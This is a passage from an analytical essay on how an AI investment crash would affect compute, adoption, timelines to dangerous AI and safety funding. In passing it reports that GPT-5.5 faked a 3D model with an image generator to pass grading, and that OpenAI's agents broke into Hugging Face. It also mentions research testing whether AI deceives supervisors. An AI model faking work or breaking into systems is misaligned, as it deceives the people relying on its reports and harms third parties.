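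Anthropic, by contrast, spent nearly $7 billion, about 70 per cent of its compute bill, on work other than serving customers in the third quarter of 2026, and most of that was research. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because one covers an industry's construction and the other a single company's bills. The absolute sums differ more clearly, since Anthropic spends more than $70 million a day on research compute, about half of what AT&T spent on research in all of 2001.

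A telecom company could therefore cut most of its capital spending and still keep a few hundred scientists for a tiny part of its budget, but an AI developer that made the same cut could keep every researcher and still do much less research.

AI companies also now pay for much of the chip progress that other markets used to fund. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia earned about 88 per cent of its revenue from data centres and about 9 per cent from gaming. If AI companies stopped buying, Nvidia would have less money to design better chips, and no other market is large enough to replace them. Sales of chips for phones, cars and personal computers would still fund some improvements in manufacturing, so progress would slow but not stop.

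The economist Carlota Perez, who studies how new technologies spread, doubts that AI data centres would help the next boom as fibre did. She told Transformer that railways and the internet gave many kinds of business access to new markets, whereas a data centre, like a very expensive steel plant, produces one thing and sells it over the existing internet.

Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, adds in the same article that AI chips are poor at storage and other ordinary work, and that many AI data centres are far from their users. In a reply below the article, a reader suggests that distance is a less serious problem, since a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to start an answer. A training centre could therefore serve chatbot users after a crash, but its chips, unlike fibre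 in the ground, would soon wear out or become outdated.

### Where the comparison is weak

Some of the most important AI research is still cheap. "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper by eight Google researchers, introduced the design behind nearly all current language models. The largest version took three and a half days to train on one machine with eight chips. Researchers short of money could still look for ideas of that kind, but they could not easily test them at full scale, and many methods that work in small models fail in large ones.

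LeCun's 1989 neural network and the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 belonged to the same family. The main differences were more data, far more computing power and several improvements in training. Research on these networks continued on small budgets through the AI winter, but they changed the field only after more than 20 years of progress in chips and after the internet made huge collections of labelled pictures possible. A crash could therefore leave researchers with plenty of ideas that they have to wait many years to use.

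Frontier models also bring in tens of billions of dollars a year, whereas most AI in 1973 had no customers. Lighthill could argue then that AI had not produced the promised results, and by 1990 many buyers of expert systems had concluded the same about theirs. The telecom bust is a closer match, since people wanted the internet all along and investors only misjudged how quickly demand would grow.

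The comparison with telecom is also imperfect. By 2001 American networks had far more potential capacity than their customers needed, whereas AI chips were still scarce in November 2026. A crash that began while compute was scarce would leave fewer bargains. But AI buyers could still be overestimating how much they need, as telecom companies did in 1999, and the shortage could become a glut once their orders arrive.

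The largest AI companies are also much richer than Lucent or Nortel were. Greenstein told Transformer that several big technology companies had held large amounts of cash for years without finding a use for it. They look more like the large firms of the 1930s, which hired the inventors that banks had stopped supporting. However, a firm in 1935 could hire an inventor for just a salary, while Google would also have to supply each new researcher with chips.

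## Would a crash widen the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for?

A crash would probably narrow the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for while it lasted, because a shortage of money slows frontier research more than it slows adoption. The gap could grow quickly again once funding returned. It would widen during the crash only if many customers dropped their AI projects or developers ended cheap access.

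### Estimating the overhang

An estimate of the gap has to start with what AI can do in real work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. They gave AI agents the same instructions and files, and trained evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

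The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects in October 2025. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In Anthropic's own results from November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent and the next best models about 21 per cent.

AI use rose much more slowly than capability. Anzoategui and colleagues measure diffusion speed by how fast the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows, which allows a rough comparison. If successful projects are counted as adopters, capability had a speed of about 3 a year. The share of EU firms using AI had a speed of 0.47 between 2024 and 2025, so capability grew more than six times as fast on this measure.

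That comparison is imprecise. The starting score of 2.5 per cent came from only six projects, so chance could easily have changed the measured rate of improvement. The share of firms using AI doesn't measure how much each firm uses it, and the two periods differ by a year. It is still hard to doubt that capability grew faster than use, since the score rose sixteenfold while the share of firms rose by half.

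The index also leaves out much of what people do for a living. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that require talking to the client, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The set covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork. Working out what the client wants can be the hardest part of an ordinary job, but the AI agents received that in writing.

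Part of the increase came from a better set-up. By mid-2026 the testers were giving each agent a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours, and a second agent that criticised its work. They also allowed up to $150 of AI use per project for Fable 5. That is close to the $200 a client paid for the median project, so an AI can pass the test without saving the client much money.

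Human judges make the index slow and expensive to run, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI judge. It tuned the AI judge until its average matched human verdicts on older models. The AI judge then passed 17.9 per cent of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges had passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to build a 3D model of a bathroom but faked a picture of it with an image generator, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model. Automatic grading would therefore make the overhang look larger than it is.

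Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, and the two best scored 65 per cent on average. They argue that benchmarks exaggerate how useful models are because designers pick tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including newer ones, and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

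The overhang is therefore real, but smaller than the difference between 41 per cent and today's use. Some of that difference is work that AI does well only under test conditions, and some is work for which AI costs too much.

### How OpenAI and others use the term

OpenAI applies the term to countries as well as to people and firms. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs its programme for governments, warns in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that a few countries could pull ahead in ways that are hard to reverse.

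OpenAI found that, among the more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, subscribers to the $20 plan in leading countries used three times as much of the models' reasoning as those in lagging ones. The highest averages were in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam. OpenAI notes that people who pay $20 a month in a poorer country are probably unusually keen users, so the ranking is a poor guide to how widely a whole population uses AI.

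Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote of a mismatch between what AI can do and the value organisations get from it, Fortune (2026) reported. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, told a summit in India that "we have not really seen enterprise AI penetrate enterprise business process", according to Marketing Edge. Companies were buying access and running trials without changing how they worked.

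The German technology site heise online objected, in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, that OpenAI's warning is also an advertisement and that AI may not be ready for use everywhere. The Epoch AI tests support the second point. But AI's faults can't fully explain slow adoption, because many people who already pay for the better tools have never tried them.

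### How a crash could slow use

Trials are the easiest AI spending to cancel, because nobody depends on them yet. If Lightcap was right that most corporate use was shallow, a large share of company AI budgets was still going to trials in early 2026. A firm that cuts costs in a recession might keep its chat subscriptions and stop the project that would have changed how it handles orders. If many firms did this, the number using AI would hardly change, but the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for would widen.

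Cheap access could end as well. Anthropic spends less than a fifth of its revenue on serving customers, so on average it can hardly be selling AI for less than it costs to run. Free services and flat monthly plans are more at risk. On OpenAI's $20 plan, light users help pay for the heaviest ones. If developers charged by use instead, prices would rise most for the heaviest users, who have gone furthest in closing the gap.

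Neither had happened on a large scale by the end of November 2026. AI companies charge business customers by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that customers bought 79 per cent more tokens than in October, while the average price fell 39 per cent. Their spending rose 8 per cent, compared with 40 per cent the month before.

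In the worst month of the sell-off, customers used much more AI, but developers earned only a little more from it. If that continued, it would narrow the gap, since lower prices encourage use and leave developers less money for research. But one month's data from a small news site can't establish a trend, and tokens are an imperfect measure of use because an agent can go through millions of them on a task that a person would consider small.

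### What AI costs to run

A crash could also make AI cheaper by leaving chips idle. Companies that rent out Nvidia's chips charge by the hour, so a glut shows up quickly in rents. The H100, launched in 2022, is still widely used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two mid-October prices for it, one from actual deals and one from advertisements. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) covers two newer chips at the end of November.

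| Nvidia chip | Date in 2026 | Rent per hour | Change over the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, actual deals | mid-October | $2.74 | not given |
| H100, median advertised price | mid-October | $3.53 | not given |
| B200 | 28 November | $9.52 | up 4.7% |
| B300 | 28 November | $10.85 | down 5.7% |

The H100 and a related chip, the H200, also became more expensive in the last week of November. Share prices had fallen steeply by then, but chips were still scarce, so the crash had not yet made computing cheaper.

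Rents can fall fast when supply catches up. Eugene Cheah's essay "$2 H100s" (2024) described how the H100's rent dropped from about $8 an hour in 2023 to about $2 in 2024, during a boom. In a crash, rents could go much lower. Including its share of the server and cooling, an H100 draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts, which costs about 12 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A creditor that took over a bankrupt neocloud's chips could rent them out at a tenth of October's rent and still cover the electricity bill, though it would also have to pay for staff and buildings.

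Lower rents matter most for work that AI can do but that isn't worth the price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) prices Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens that a customer sends and $40 per million that the model writes, less than its predecessor cost. But the model writes a lot, and O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that it cost $26.54 and took 45 minutes per task on a set of standard tests. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, judge that many tasks are already not worth its price.

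The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling by a factor of at least nine a year on average, according to research by Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI in 2025. At that rate, a task that cost $26.54 in November 2026 would cost about $3 a year later and 33 cents after two years. Better chips account for a factor of only about 1.4 a year, and the rest comes from better methods and competition. A crash would slow the search for better methods but might increase competition for the remaining customers, and idle chips would push prices down further.

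### How far behind the cheap models are

Customers can also save money by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These are usually much cheaper than the leading closed models. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

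In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first date when a public closed model scored at least as well on an index of many tests.

| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
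| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 days |

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models, which had improved since its release. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the full lag may be longer.

How far open-weight models lag also depends on the kind of work. In cybersecurity, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI estimate that they are six to seven months behind (*The Epoch Brief*, 23 October 2026). When Epoch AI tested open-weight models on its own work, they struggled even with well-defined tasks. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo costs about a tenth as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5, but it passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, against 85 per cent for Opus 5.5 (The Rundown AI, "Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights", December 2026).

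If a crash halved the pace of the frontier but left open-weight developers at full speed, Kimi's 93-day lag would close in about six months and Ergo's in about a year. Customers could then get the best AI at the lowest price. But most open-weight developers also need investors, and a crash that slowed them as much as it slowed the leaders would leave the lag unchanged.

### Why small budgets might catch up anyway

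Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models with small budgets, which they call meek, will approach the best ones even if the leaders keep spending more. Their reason is diminishing returns to compute. They start from a standard formula for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the effective compute used in training, and 1.7 is a floor that the loss cannot go below, however much compute is used. The exponent is small, so ten times the compute removes only about 30 per cent of the loss above that floor.

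Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who both start with $1,000. Better chips multiply the effective compute a dollar buys by 1.4 a year, and better methods multiply it by 2.8. Both developers get these gains, so the one with a fixed budget increases its effective compute 3.9-fold a year. The other also increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold.

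The bigger spender pulls ahead at first, and with these numbers the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. By then the bigger spender has removed most of the loss that compute can remove, while the smaller spender is still improving, so the difference falls to about 0.09 by the tenth year.

The result is even stronger for people who only run models. Under the same formula, a tenfold cut in running costs lets a user afford a model ten times as large, equivalent to one trained with about 100 times the compute. Running costs are falling ninefold a year, so a user with a small fixed budget can soon afford models close to the best.

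Gundlach and colleagues also tested what would happen if the leader's spending stopped growing after five years, and the gap hardly changed. By the formula, it would be about 0.12 two years after the halt, compared with 0.14 if spending had kept growing. A crash would do little to help small developers catch up, because the leaders' extra money was already buying little. This calculation assumes that chips and methods keep improving at the same rate for everyone, which a crash would make less likely.

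The evidence since then is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models on one widely used test, but their data on training budgets were inconclusive. Raschka's lags show no clear fall between 2024 and 2026. METR's time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, so a lag of 93 days is nearly a full doubling, compared with less than half of one at the old pace. Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects as its nearest rivals, which would be surprising if the best models were converging.

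One explanation is that predicting human text is no longer the main source of progress. Gundlach and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning and training on synthetic data may break their theory, because an AI can then learn skills that its training text did not contain. Developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning since 2024. Gundlach and colleagues also note that a tiny difference in loss (average prediction error) can accompany a large difference in ability. Few words in most text depend on arithmetic, for example, so learning it barely lowers a model's loss. The theory is therefore better evidence that last year's AI will become cheap than that cheap AI will match this year's best.

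### Would progress jump when the money came back?

The argument that a stall leads to a sudden jump grew out of a debate over deliberate pauses. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training any AI more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Critics, including the AI researcher Nora Belrose in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" (2023), answered that a pause would create a compute overhang.

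The argument is that if developers stop training larger models while chips and research methods keep improving, the AI they could build for the same money would become more capable. When the pause ends, developers would use all of these gains at once. Capability would then jump past levels it would otherwise have reached one at a time, giving safety researchers less time to study each.

At the growth rates in Gundlach and colleagues' model, better chips and methods would multiply what a fixed budget buys by about 15 over two years. Given the link between compute and time horizons that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, a developer that had trained nothing new during those years could then release a model with a horizon about 3.4 times as long as its last model's. That single release would bring about one year of progress on the 2019–2025 trend.

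The leap would probably be smaller in a funding crash. Researchers need compute to test new methods, and if the compute for their experiments stopped growing, the earlier flat-compute estimate implies that software would improve about 3.5-fold in two years instead of nearly eightfold. The horizon would then jump about 2.4-fold.

Developers would also still be free to train models during a crash, whereas a legal pause would make them all wait while unused gains piled up. Google, for example, could buy cheap chips from a bankrupt neocloud in the first month and start training. The overhang of unused gains would shrink as fast as it formed, and progress would come in smaller steps than after a pause.

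Chip makers would slow down too. Nvidia would have less money to design new chips, and factories would cut back. Micron reduced its capital spending by about 40 per cent in 2023, when the price of memory chips collapsed. New factories take years to build, so cuts made during a crash would limit the supply of chips well after investors had returned. A deliberate pause might have the same effect if chip makers expected it to last, but a short one would leave their orders and loans intact.

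Idle chips also lose much of their value within a few years, while fibre lasts for decades. If new chips offer 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, a chip bought at the start of a crash is worth about half its price after two years and less than a fifth after five. The largest cloud companies depreciate their servers over five or six years.

This reply is stronger for a long crash than for a short one. In October 2026 the H100 was four years old and still rented for more than it had in 2024, so most chips would still work well after a two-year crash. After six or seven years, most of the stockpile would be scrap, and developers would have to buy new chips regardless of what had piled up.

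The money might also be slow to return, as it was after the telecom bust. Investors who had just lost a fortune on the last round of training would be less willing to fund the next one than investors who had been waiting out a pause. A jump needs both a stockpile and someone willing to pay to use it, and after a crash few people would be willing to pay.

A jump is still possible. A new method found on cheap chips could persuade investors to come back all at once, and the chips to run it might already be in place. Falling chip rents would be the earliest sign of this risk, because an overhang can't build up while every chip is rented. At the end of November 2026, most rents were still rising.

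### A two-year crash in numbers

In this example, the frontier and use both start at 100 on the same scale. Before the crash, the frontier triples every year and use grows by 50 per cent a year. During the two years of the crash, the frontier grows by 30 per cent a year and use by 40 per cent. For the next two years, the frontier quadruples each year as developers work through what has accumulated, and use returns to growing by 50 per cent a year. The rates are illustrative, but the frontier's rates before and during the crash are close to the earlier estimates for time horizons.

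| | Year 0 | Year 2, crash begins | Year 4, crash ends | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | 100 | 900 | 1,521 | 24,336 |
| Use | 100 | 225 | 441 | 992 |

The frontier is 4 times as high as use when the crash begins and 3.4 times as high when it ends, so the gap narrows slightly. Two years later, in the sixth year, the frontier has rebounded to about 25 times use. Without a crash, the frontier would have reached 72,900 by then and use 1,139, a ratio of 64. The crash therefore leaves the frontier two-thirds lower than it would have been, and use only 13 per cent lower.

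The overhang would shrink during the crash only if use grew faster than the frontier. If customers cancelled their trials and use grew by only 10 per cent a year, it would reach 272 by the fourth year. The ratio would rise from 4 to 5.6, so the overhang would widen even though the frontier had almost stalled.

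## How much time would a crash give safety work?

A one-year crash that halved the compute for AI research would probably delay dangerous AI by five to seven months. A permanent crash could delay it by years. Safety researchers would gain much less if the cuts came too late to affect the models that worry them, or if developers caught up quickly once the money returned.

### Turning a slower pace into months

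A hypothetical developer would need 24 months to reach a milestone at the old pace of progress, before AI began to speed up research. If AI now makes researchers four times as fast, Greenblatt's formula gives a pace of 1.76 times the old one. The developer would then reach the milestone in 24 / 1.76, or 13.6 months.

Suppose a crash starts today and lasts a year. The developer has half the experiment compute it would have had, its training compute stops growing, and its pace falls to 1.05 times the old pace. In those 12 months it makes as much progress as it would have made in 12.6 months at the old pace. Once funding returns, it covers the remaining 11.4 months of progress in 6.5 months, at 1.76 times the old pace. It reaches the milestone after 18.5 months instead of 13.6, a delay of about five months.

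There is a shorter way to get the same answer:

delay = length of the crash × (1 − pace in the crash / pace without it)

This formula doesn't depend on the distance to the milestone, so a one-year crash delays every milestone reached after the crash ends by the same amount. If the crash never ends, the developer needs 24 / 1.05, or 22.9, months, and the delay is about nine months. The table shows the same calculation without help from AI, and with a labour speed-up of 2.5, Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic.

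| Labour speed-up | Months to the milestone without a crash | Delay from a one-year crash | Delay from a permanent crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 6 months | 2 years |
| 2.5 times | 17 | 5 months | 13 months |
| 4 times | 14 | 5 months | 9 months |

AI help makes little difference to the delay from a short crash, because it speeds up work both during the crash and outside it. It matters much more in a permanent crash, where the developer has to do all the remaining work at the slower pace.

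Each pace is constant in these figures, but in the earlier three-year example the pace kept falling while compute was frozen. With the same values as that example, a one-year freeze delays the milestone by about seven months, whether or not AI speeds up labour. A permanent freeze delays it by about four and a half years if AI speeds up labour fourfold, and by about ten years if it provides no speed-up.

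A freeze of that length is unlikely, since even flat spending would add chips every year. AI would probably also keep improving as a researcher. If its labour speed-up tripled every year, the developer would reach the milestone in about two and a half years despite the freeze, still more than a year late. The estimated delay from a short crash is therefore fairly stable, at five to seven months, while the delay from a long one depends almost entirely on how much AI can do without more chips.

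### How this compares with a deliberate slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Anthropic has since taken two steps, and forecasters have estimated what each would achieve.

The delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next big training run sounds like the larger step. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, it sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. By Greenblatt's formula, permanently losing six weeks of growth in training compute would set Anthropic back about eight days, at a labour speed-up of four. In fact Anthropic keeps the chips, and its researchers can go on running experiments until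 January.

The other step is a waiting period. After finishing a new frontier model, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on the next one. Amodei wants a law setting the wait at 60 to 90 days. The table gives Lifland's median estimates, which assume that developers apply the wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. In the longer case, they also assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

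| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for superintelligence, with a 60-day wait delaying it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. They attribute their results to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one on hold.

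A one-year crash would therefore delay dangerous AI about as long as the strictest waiting period Amodei proposes, and perhaps 50 times as long as Anthropic's postponement of a training run. The crash has a larger effect because it takes away chips for a year, and an older model can stand in for a newer one but not for missing chips.

But neither measure comes close to what its supporters say is needed. Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In the steady-pace example with a fourfold speed-up, no crash could give a full year, because the developer would reach the milestone within 23 months even if funding never recovered. If the pace kept falling, as in the frozen-compute example, the freeze would have to last about 19 months to give a full year. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small,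 and doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent AI.

One advantage of a crash over a pause by a single company is that it slows competitors too. Lifland argues for international agreement because America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown needed. If a crash slowed developers in both countries equally, America would keep its lead. If it mostly slowed American developers, the lead would shrink, and those companies would be under more pressure to hurry when their funding recovered.

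### Published views on crashes and AI timelines

Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, expected a crash to cause "a modest lengthening of AI timelines", meaning the time until AI transforms the world. The main reason was that investors would have less capital to offer, so start-ups without revenue might fail. Todd thought a 50 per cent fall in AI share prices might add a couple of years.

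Only part of those two years is delay. Todd also treats a crash as possible evidence that investors expect slower adoption of AI in the near term. That would be a reason to forecast the milestone later, even if developers kept all their chips. This part of the change would give safety researchers no extra time, because the milestone was always further away than it seemed.

Todd also notes that Nvidia's shares fell by 60 per cent in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that year, and METR's time horizons kept doubling about every seven months. Share prices can therefore fall steeply without slowing frontier research. However, training was then cheap enough for a rich company to fund from its ordinary income.

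Mowshowitz went further than Todd in 2025, expecting such a crisis to have at most a modest effect on when dangerous superintelligence arrives. One objection is that developers rely on raising enormous sums to build data centres. His view is most plausible for Google, which pays for most of its building itself, and least plausible for OpenAI.

*Finance and AI Timelines*, a 2025 forum post, argues that the delay might be large even if developers survive. In a bear market, investors would demand profits, and a superhuman AI researcher is not a profitable product. Developers would move people and compute to products that customers pay for, such as customer-service agents, and progress would have to wait for ordinary revenue growth. One reader replied that frontier research could continue inside profitable technology giants or with government money, and thought that the American and Chinese governments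 might both step in to avoid losing the race.

Work for customers and work on the frontier overlap far more than the post assumed. Anthropic built much of its revenue on coding tools, and a better coding agent is also a better research assistant. But pressure to earn revenue would still push a developer towards cheaper models and away from uncertain experiments.

A commenter on *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* expects the compute behind the leading models to grow 200- to 400-fold by 2031, but thinks a burst bubble might leave it at as little as a third of that level. Growth at that pace would roughly triple compute each year for five or six years. A threefold loss would therefore put developers about a year behind in compute, and less in capability if AI can make up for some of the shortfall.

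People who expect compute growth to slow permanently forecast the longest delays. Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast of a seven-year delay for one-month tasks at 80 per cent reliability on a planned slowdown, not a crash. Their model assumes there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. They call this assumption contestable.

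Disagreement about how long a crash would delay AI is mostly about whether AI labour can replace compute. If it can, a long crash would set developers back by months, but if compute is the bottleneck, it would delay everything by years. METR's evidence from Anthropic favours a substantial role for AI labour, but nobody has yet seen AI speed up research during a chip shortage.

Estimates of the delay from a crash should also exclude any slowdown that would have happened anyway. Epoch AI has argued that compute growth is likely to slow soon even without a crash, because larger projects take longer to finish and uncertain returns will make investors proceed in smaller steps. The delay caused by a crash would be shorter when measured against that slower path than against the old trend.

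### Would the crash come too late?

A crash can delay only milestones that developers have not yet reached. On 10 November, ten days before the worst week for technology shares ended, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

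Their methods gave median dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. These dates depended most on METR's report on Anthropic, and METR's plausible range for the acceleration was wide, so they could all move together if the report was wrong.

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests early 2028 as the median date for superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026) is more cautious in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

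The example of a milestone 24 months away at the old pace fits these forecasts. With a fourfold speed-up, a developer that started in December 2026 would reach it in early 2028. But companies have already committed to much of the compute due in 2027, so the cuts might take a year to reach the developer and slow only the last few weeks of work. The milestone would then arrive about one month late instead of five.

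A developer that ran out of cash would face cuts sooner, because it would have to give up its short-term compute deals. But another developer, perhaps Google, could then use the chips, and the first dangerous model might appear at almost the same time as it would have without the crash.

If there is an even chance that the milestone arrives before the cuts do much, and a one-year crash otherwise delays it by five months, the expected delay is roughly two and a half months. If the milestone is not due until the 2030s, the expected delay is the full five to seven months for a one-year crash, and possibly much more for a long one.

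Mowshowitz warns against plans that would run out of time if the crucial events came in 2027, and equally against plans that would fail if they came later. The possibility of a crash is a good reason to heed the second warning, but current forecasts give no reason to count on a crash.

### Early months and late months

How much a five-month delay helps safety work depends on when it happens. The June 2026 essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* describes a critical window, the range of capabilities just below the dangerous level. Safety work is most productive in this window because researchers can experiment on models that closely resemble the dangerous ones, and the models themselves are good enough to help with the research.

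A pause that ends before the window opens delays the window but gives researchers no more time inside it. They may even get less if a compute overhang lets developers catch up quickly after the pause.

In the same example, suppose the last six months of the 24 months of progress make up the critical window. The table compares a crash that starts now with one that starts when the window opens, using a labour speed-up of four. In the third row, developers rebound to 2.5 times the old pace after the crash.

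| Case | Months until the milestone | Months inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | 13.6 | 3.4 |
| One-year crash now, then the same pace as before | 18.5 | 3.4 |
| One-year crash now, then a rebound | 16.6 | 2.4 |
| Crash that starts when the window opens | 16.0 | 5.7 |

The late crash delays the milestone by 2.3 months, all inside the window, while the early crash delays it by nearly five months, all before the window. The late crash is therefore worth more if a month inside the window is worth more than about two months before it.

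The rebound cancels two of the five months and shortens the window by one. This leaves a gain of four early months and a loss of one late month, so the crash would do net harm to safety work if a late month were worth more than about four early ones. Nobody has measured that ratio, but it could well exceed four for research that needs to examine the most advanced models, such as testing whether a particular AI deceives its supervisors.

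For other work, early months are nearly as valuable. Governments need time to hire inspectors and pass laws, and companies need time to secure their buildings against spies. Much of this does not require the latest model. Some research on older models also applies to newer ones. A crash in 2027 would help this work even if it ended well before the window opened, as long as the work was still funded.

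More time inside the window is not always good either. The essay points out that spies have longer to steal a model while it sits just below the dangerous level, and that its capabilities have longer to spread to people who would misuse them. The extra time helps only if people use it to prepare. According to the essay, returns would probably also diminish, because researchers eventually learn most of what they can from a given generation of models and need somewhat better ones to continue.

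A government could try to slow AI gradually and keep it slow through the window, which is roughly what the essay recommends. Nobody can time a crash this way. It might end just as the window opened, leaving developers with new money and a strong incentive to make up lost ground, although investors might return too slowly for a full rebound.

### If only use slowed

If a crash slowed the spread of AI but not frontier research, safety researchers would gain no time. The June essay makes a related argument against a flat tax on AI use, because misalignment and catastrophic misuse mostly come from more capable models, not from wider use of existing ones.

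When hospitals, banks and government offices use AI, they find out how it fails, and they learn to check its work and respond when something goes wrong. A crash that made firms cancel their AI projects would also reduce these opportunities to learn. The essay objects to bans on data centres partly for the same reason, arguing that slower use of weaker AI would give up an opportunity to stress-test institutions.

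Unemployment is the exception because workers lose jobs when firms use AI, not when a developer finishes training a model. Slower use would therefore give governments more time to set up retraining or income support, though they might not use that time, since they would be under less pressure to act while few people were losing their jobs. If use stayed low for several years, it would also hurt developers' revenue and eventually slow frontier research.

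## What would a crash do to safety funding and regulation?

A crash would probably cost independent safety groups much of the new money they expect, because their richest prospective donors own shares in AI companies. The effect on regulation would depend largely on why investors had pulled out. If AI had disappointed them, politicians might dismiss warnings about dangerous AI as part of the hype. If investors mainly feared debt or high interest rates, the warnings would be as credible as before.

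Safety work benefits from a delay of five to seven months only if somebody pays researchers and officials to use it.

### Who pays for safety research

Developers pay for much of the safety research themselves, since outsiders rarely get full access to the newest models. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work has "for-profit value" as well as a public benefit. Anthropic does not publish a safety budget. If safety received 5 per cent of the company's third-quarter spending on compute not used to serve customers, that would be about $350 million.

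Outside grants are much smaller. One of the largest outside funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. It has given more than $8 billion since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), but that total includes global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that it gave a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

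Other funders work on a smaller scale. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes the technical research the foundation wants to fund. Some developers also support outside researchers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per grant in credits for the company's model-training service. The company could easily withdraw these credits if it ran short of chips.

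Government safety funding depends least on AI wealth. The UK AI Security Institute put its budget at £66 million a year in 2025. Founders Pledge (2026), a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, notes that the British and American institutes are small and that developers cooperate with them voluntarily. A crash confined to AI would barely affect these budgets, but a recession might reduce them.

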